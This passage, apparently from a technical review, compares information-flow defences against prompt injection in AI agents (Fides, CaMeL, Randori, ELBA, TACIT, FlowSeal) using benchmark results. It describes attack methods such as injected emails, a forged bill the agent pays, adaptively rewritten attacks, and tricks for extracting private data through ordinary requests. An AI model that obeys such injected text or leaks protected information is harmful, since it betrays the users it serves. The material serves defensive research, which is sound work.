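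For each pair, the benchmark plants the attacker's text in data that the agent may read during the user task. After the run, one function checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and another checks whether it did what the attacker wanted. The benchmark also runs the user tasks without any attack.

AgentDojo doesn't record which data is secret or untrusted, so Costa and colleagues had to add the labels that a taint tracker needs. They marked a field as untrusted if any injection task plants text in it, so a single attack through an email body makes all email bodies untrusted. This gives a clear baseline, but it also means the labels can't miss any attack in the benchmark. A developer who labels real data doesn't have a list of the attacks, so their labels could miss some.

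They also chose a policy for each tool. Bank transfers, hotel bookings and file deletions require a trusted call. A tool that sends messages may run if the call is trusted, or if the recipients are allowed to read the content and it contains no untrusted link.

### Fides in 2025

Costa and colleagues ran their main tests with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Without policy checks, the basic planner carried out 152 injections. Fides carried out 21, because its model could still open untrusted variables and then keep acting. With policy checks, neither planner carried out any. Many attacks failed even against the basic planner without checks, which carried out 48 in banking and 60 in Slack.

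The count of zero successful attacks depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's check still reported a few successes with policies on, but the researchers discounted them after examining them by hand. In some cases, the policy had blocked the call, but AgentDojo had counted the attempt as a success. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as posting a message without links to a Slack channel whose members were all allowed to read its contents. Such a message discloses nothing, but Mallory could use it to tell Alice's colleagues something false.

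The planners completed these shares of the user tasks when there was no attack:

| Environment | Basic planner, no policies | Basic planner, policies | Fides, policies | Gain from Fides under policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | +22.0 |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | −32.0 |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | +15.0 |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | +27.6 |
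| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | +8.15 |

The paper reports the last figure as an average gain of 8% (percentage points). This average combines large gains in three environments with a larger loss in travel. Many travel tasks need only tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context, so the basic planner could read everything and still finish them. With Fides, GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. The average also gives the 16 banking tasks the same weight as the 40 workspace tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 11 points.

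With the reasoning model o1, the unweighted gain rose to 16 points. Even then, Fides with policies completed 23 points fewer than the basic planner without them. (These scores treat a blocked call as final, although a user could often approve it.)

### Randori and CaMeL in 2026

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, their agent built in LLMbda, on the banking tasks. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack (48 runs) and each of the 144 pairs of task and attack three times (432 runs). They also reran CaMeL with two of their three models. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

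| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attack, with 95% interval | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% ± 18.9 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% ± 20.0 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% ± 22.0 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% ± 24.2 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% ± 23.3 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, no policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 1 of 240 |
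| CaMeL, no policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% ± 21.4 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 0 of 357 |

Randori always enforces its label checks, yet it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies. Turning on CaMeL's policies cut its completion rate roughly in half.

The intervals are wide because there are only 16 tasks, and repeated runs of a task don't count as additional tasks. With GPT-5.2, the interval for Randori is about 56% to 94% and the interval for CaMeL with policies is 11% to 64%, so they overlap slightly. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be a more sensitive test.

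The comparison also doesn't isolate the quality of the tracking. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planning model can endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, Randori completed six fewer runs with Qwen3.7-plus and five fewer with MiMo-v2.5, but still more than CaMeL with policies. Three of the banking tasks depend on endorsement because they tell the agent to act on a file.

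Redesigning the system can't recover all such losses. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents without using a language model and found that rearranging the agents and their tools slows the spread of restrictive labels but can't fully prevent it.

### Attacks that planning first already stops

Randori and CaMeL both write a program before they read untrusted data, which defeats many attacks without relying on label checks. Garby and colleagues therefore divided the 144 banking pairs into two categories.

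Category A contains 97 pairs in which the attack needs a tool call or file read that the program for the user's task would never include. For example, if Alice asks only for a summary of recent transactions, the program has no line that sends money, so an injected instruction to transfer money cannot cause a transfer. Category B contains the other 47 pairs, in which the program for the user's task might be enough to carry out the attack. About two-thirds of a perfect score on all 144 pairs comes from planning before reading, and only one-third could come from the label checks.

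Planning first failed twice in category A, both times when CaMeL ran without policies. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that called whichever tool the file named. This loop satisfies control-flow integrity, but it lets whoever wrote the file choose every call.

Even category B is a weak test of enforcement with current models, because CaMeL without policies resisted all 141 of the category's attacks with GPT-5.2 and 138 with MiMo-v2.5. Successful attacks tend to involve the same few requests. When Girrens and Wang tested SPA without flow checks, all four successful attacks in the ordinary AgentDojo suites came from a single banking task about following a file's instructions.

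### Forcing the model to obey

Zhou and colleagues had the same difficulty on the Slack tasks. Their Haskell system, called ELBA in the current version of their paper and TypeGuard by Garby and colleagues, resisted all 105 attacks even without policies, with every model they tried (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5). So did CaMeL.

To test the policies themselves, they simulated a model that has already fallen for the injection. Whenever a sub-agent received data containing the attack, they removed its real task from the prompt and left only the data. The results over 735 runs per model were:

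| Model | Successful attacks, no policies | Successful attacks, policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 310 | 0 | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 275 | 0 | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 114 | 0 | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 195 | 0 | 67% | 40% |

This is better evidence for enforcement than a model's refusal to follow an injection, because the same attacks often succeeded without the policies. The researchers discounted 29 runs by hand because AgentDojo had wrongly scored them as successful attacks. The policies also reduced task completion under attack from 73% to 44% across the four models.

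Garby and colleagues cite results in which TypeGuard, when there were no attacks, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL with policies completed 7. On the newer models, ELBA with policies completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT, which relies on Scala's types instead of run-time labels, on all four AgentDojo environments. Only one of 1,926 attack attempts succeeded across two models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed an average of 53% of tasks across the environments, compared with 39% in CaMeL's published results. That gap is largely due to the travel environment, where CaMeL completed only 1.4% of tasks. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 57% and CaMeL 72%.

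These figures can't be used to rank Fides, Randori, ELBA and TACIT because they come from tests with different environments, models, policies and numbers of repetitions. Planning order also matters. ELBA and TACIT let a model write more code after reading untrusted data, so for them every pair is effectively in category B.

### What zero successful attacks shows

Suppose an agent resists all n attacks in a test. The lower end of the 95% interval that Garby and colleagues use is then

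n / (n + 1.96²).

For the 47 pairs in category B, this gives 47 / 50.84 = 92.4%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with an attack success rate of up to 7.6% on similar pairs. Running each pair three times doesn't justify using n = 141, because the repetitions aren't independent attacks.

Even this interval assumes the attacks are a random sample of the ones the agent will face, but Mallory can keep rewriting her email until something works. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested this on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro, protected by a filter called PIGuard. The fixed attacks never succeeded, but attacks generated for the test succeeded 8.2% of the time.

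A theorem about information flow covers every text that Mallory could write. If LLMbda's labels are correct and a program contains no endorsements, untrusted data can affect a trusted result only through whether the run finishes. But the guarantee depends on developers labelling the sources and writing the policies correctly, and a test can show that they haven't. *Bounded Agents* (2026) forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to make the attacker's calls in 609 pairs of AgentDojo tasks. Eighteen attacks succeeded despite enforcement, four of them because the policy lacked a rule for a particular combination of actions.

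A theorem can also hold in a run that harms the user. The two successful attacks on Randori didn't contradict LLMbda's proofs, because the program had endorsed the data that caused the harm.

### Secrets that an outsider simply asks for

Prompt injection isn't the only way to extract a secret. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied outsiders who try to get private information through ordinary requests. In one scenario, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife, Emily, wants to learn it. The researchers devised three ways for Emily to ask:

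- She shares a document and invites the agent to fill in its section.
- She lists true and invented facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the errors, so the entries that remain are the true ones.
- She emails the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks it to write down the details.

They compared their defence, FlowSeal, with a strict prompt that tells the model to check identities and obtain consent before sharing. Each attack ran three times in 105 scenarios, with these shares of the sensitive items leaking:

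| Request | Strict prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split the request across two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The prompt failed because the model didn't recognise these requests as requests for information. FlowSeal labels records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share outside, so the model can't skip the check. With FlowSeal, the model completed 72.4% of the harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% with the strict prompt. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of items past another defence and none past FlowSeal.

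Shim and colleagues prove that text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if a second language model makes a mistake. This model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and decides whether the text reveals anything, and it can miss a paraphrase. The software guarantees that the comparison takes place, but the theorem doesn't bound how often the model is wrong.

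This second model also makes the system useful. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked all unknown recipients, leakage in the shared-document attack stayed low at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When they let everything through, the agent completed 79.4% of the harmless tasks, but leakage was 24.9%.

FlowSeal also withheld information that it should have shared. In a separate test, the data owner agreed to release the information whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal disclosed 32.7% of the authorised items, while the other defences disclosed between 61.0% and 85.6%. It was less likely than the others to ask for consent.

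The researchers didn't test Fides. In the planning loop that Costa and colleagues define, ordinary software checks the policy before each tool call, but the researchers say the language model enforces Fides's policies.

Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a software project containing a folder of secrets, then tried to extract the secrets through both injections and direct requests. They ran 131 trials with each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. Neither model revealed anything when TACIT's types protected the folder. Without that protection, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Most of the leaks occurred when users asked for the secrets or pretended to be administrators. As with prompt injection, the protection made more difference for the model that was worse at resisting attacks by itself.

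### A forged bill

A policy based only on tools and labels cannot distinguish two calls that use the same tool and carry the same labels. If one is harmful and the other is what the user wanted, the policy either allows both or blocks both.

Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Suppose Alice's file contains her landlord's bill in one run and Mallory's forgery in another. The tool and the labels are the same in both runs, so a program that endorses the bill also endorses the forgery and pays Mallory. A program that endorses neither leaves the landlord unpaid.

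According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, and CaMeL's designers placed it outside their threat model. The risk grows as users delegate more to the agent. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when users delegated the most and 13.9% when they delegated the least.

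Better evidence of each bill's origin would help. If the landlord signed bills digitally, the system could label a correctly signed bill as trusted and leave the forgery untrusted, because Mallory couldn't produce a valid signature.

Without a signature, the system has to examine the payment itself. It could compare the account number with the one Alice paid last month and ask her about any change, showing both numbers. A first payment to a new landlord has no earlier number to compare, so Alice would need to confirm the number another way, such as by phone.

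### A summary that repeats the attacker's claim

Suppose Alice asks for a summary of some hotel reviews, and Mallory has posted one that tells the model to recommend her hotel. The summary gets the same untrusted label whether the model reports the reviews fairly or follows Mallory's instruction. Requiring noninterference wouldn't help, because a summary that didn't depend on the reviews would be useless.

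AgentDojo includes an injection that makes the agent praise a particular place. Costa and colleagues don't try to block it, since it changes neither the planner's actions nor who learns a secret. They note that the text keeps its untrusted label, which an interface could show to the user. Alice could then see that strangers influenced the summary, but an honest summary would have the same label.

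AgentDojo's scoring can also miss this distinction. In TACIT's only failure, the user asked the agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel and quoted the reviews word for word. AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the other hotel's name appeared in the quotation.

A system can detect a distorted summary only by comparing it with its sources. It could require a supporting passage for every claim and let Alice open the passage. It could also have a quarantined model summarise each review in a separate conversation, so that Mallory's review could distort only its own summary. Neither measure would reveal a false review. For that, the system would need independent evidence, such as ratings restricted to guests who had stayed at the hotel.

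### A wrong guess from trusted data

An agent can also do harm when no attacker is involved. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks how much a New Year's gift cost. The planner couldn't see the bank transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. Only one payment was dated January 1, so the planner assumed it was the gift and gave the right amount.

If that payment had been Alice's rent, the planner would have had the same kind of trusted data and might have made the same guess. Suppose Alice had also asked the agent to request half the cost of the gift from Carol. The request would carry the label T even if the amount was wrong, because the label records where the date and amount came from, not whether the inference was sound. Odersky and colleagues likewise exclude correctness from TACIT's guarantees.

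A strict integrity policy can even encourage such guesses. Instead of guessing, the planner could have checked the payment's description, but reading it would have made the context untrusted and blocked the request to Carol.

One remedy is for trusted software to check a condition before the call, in this case that the payment was for a gift. A quarantined model could read the description and answer yes or no. That would catch the rent payment but also let whoever wrote the description influence the call. Alternatively, the agent could show Alice the payment and ask whether it was for the gift, which she probably knows.
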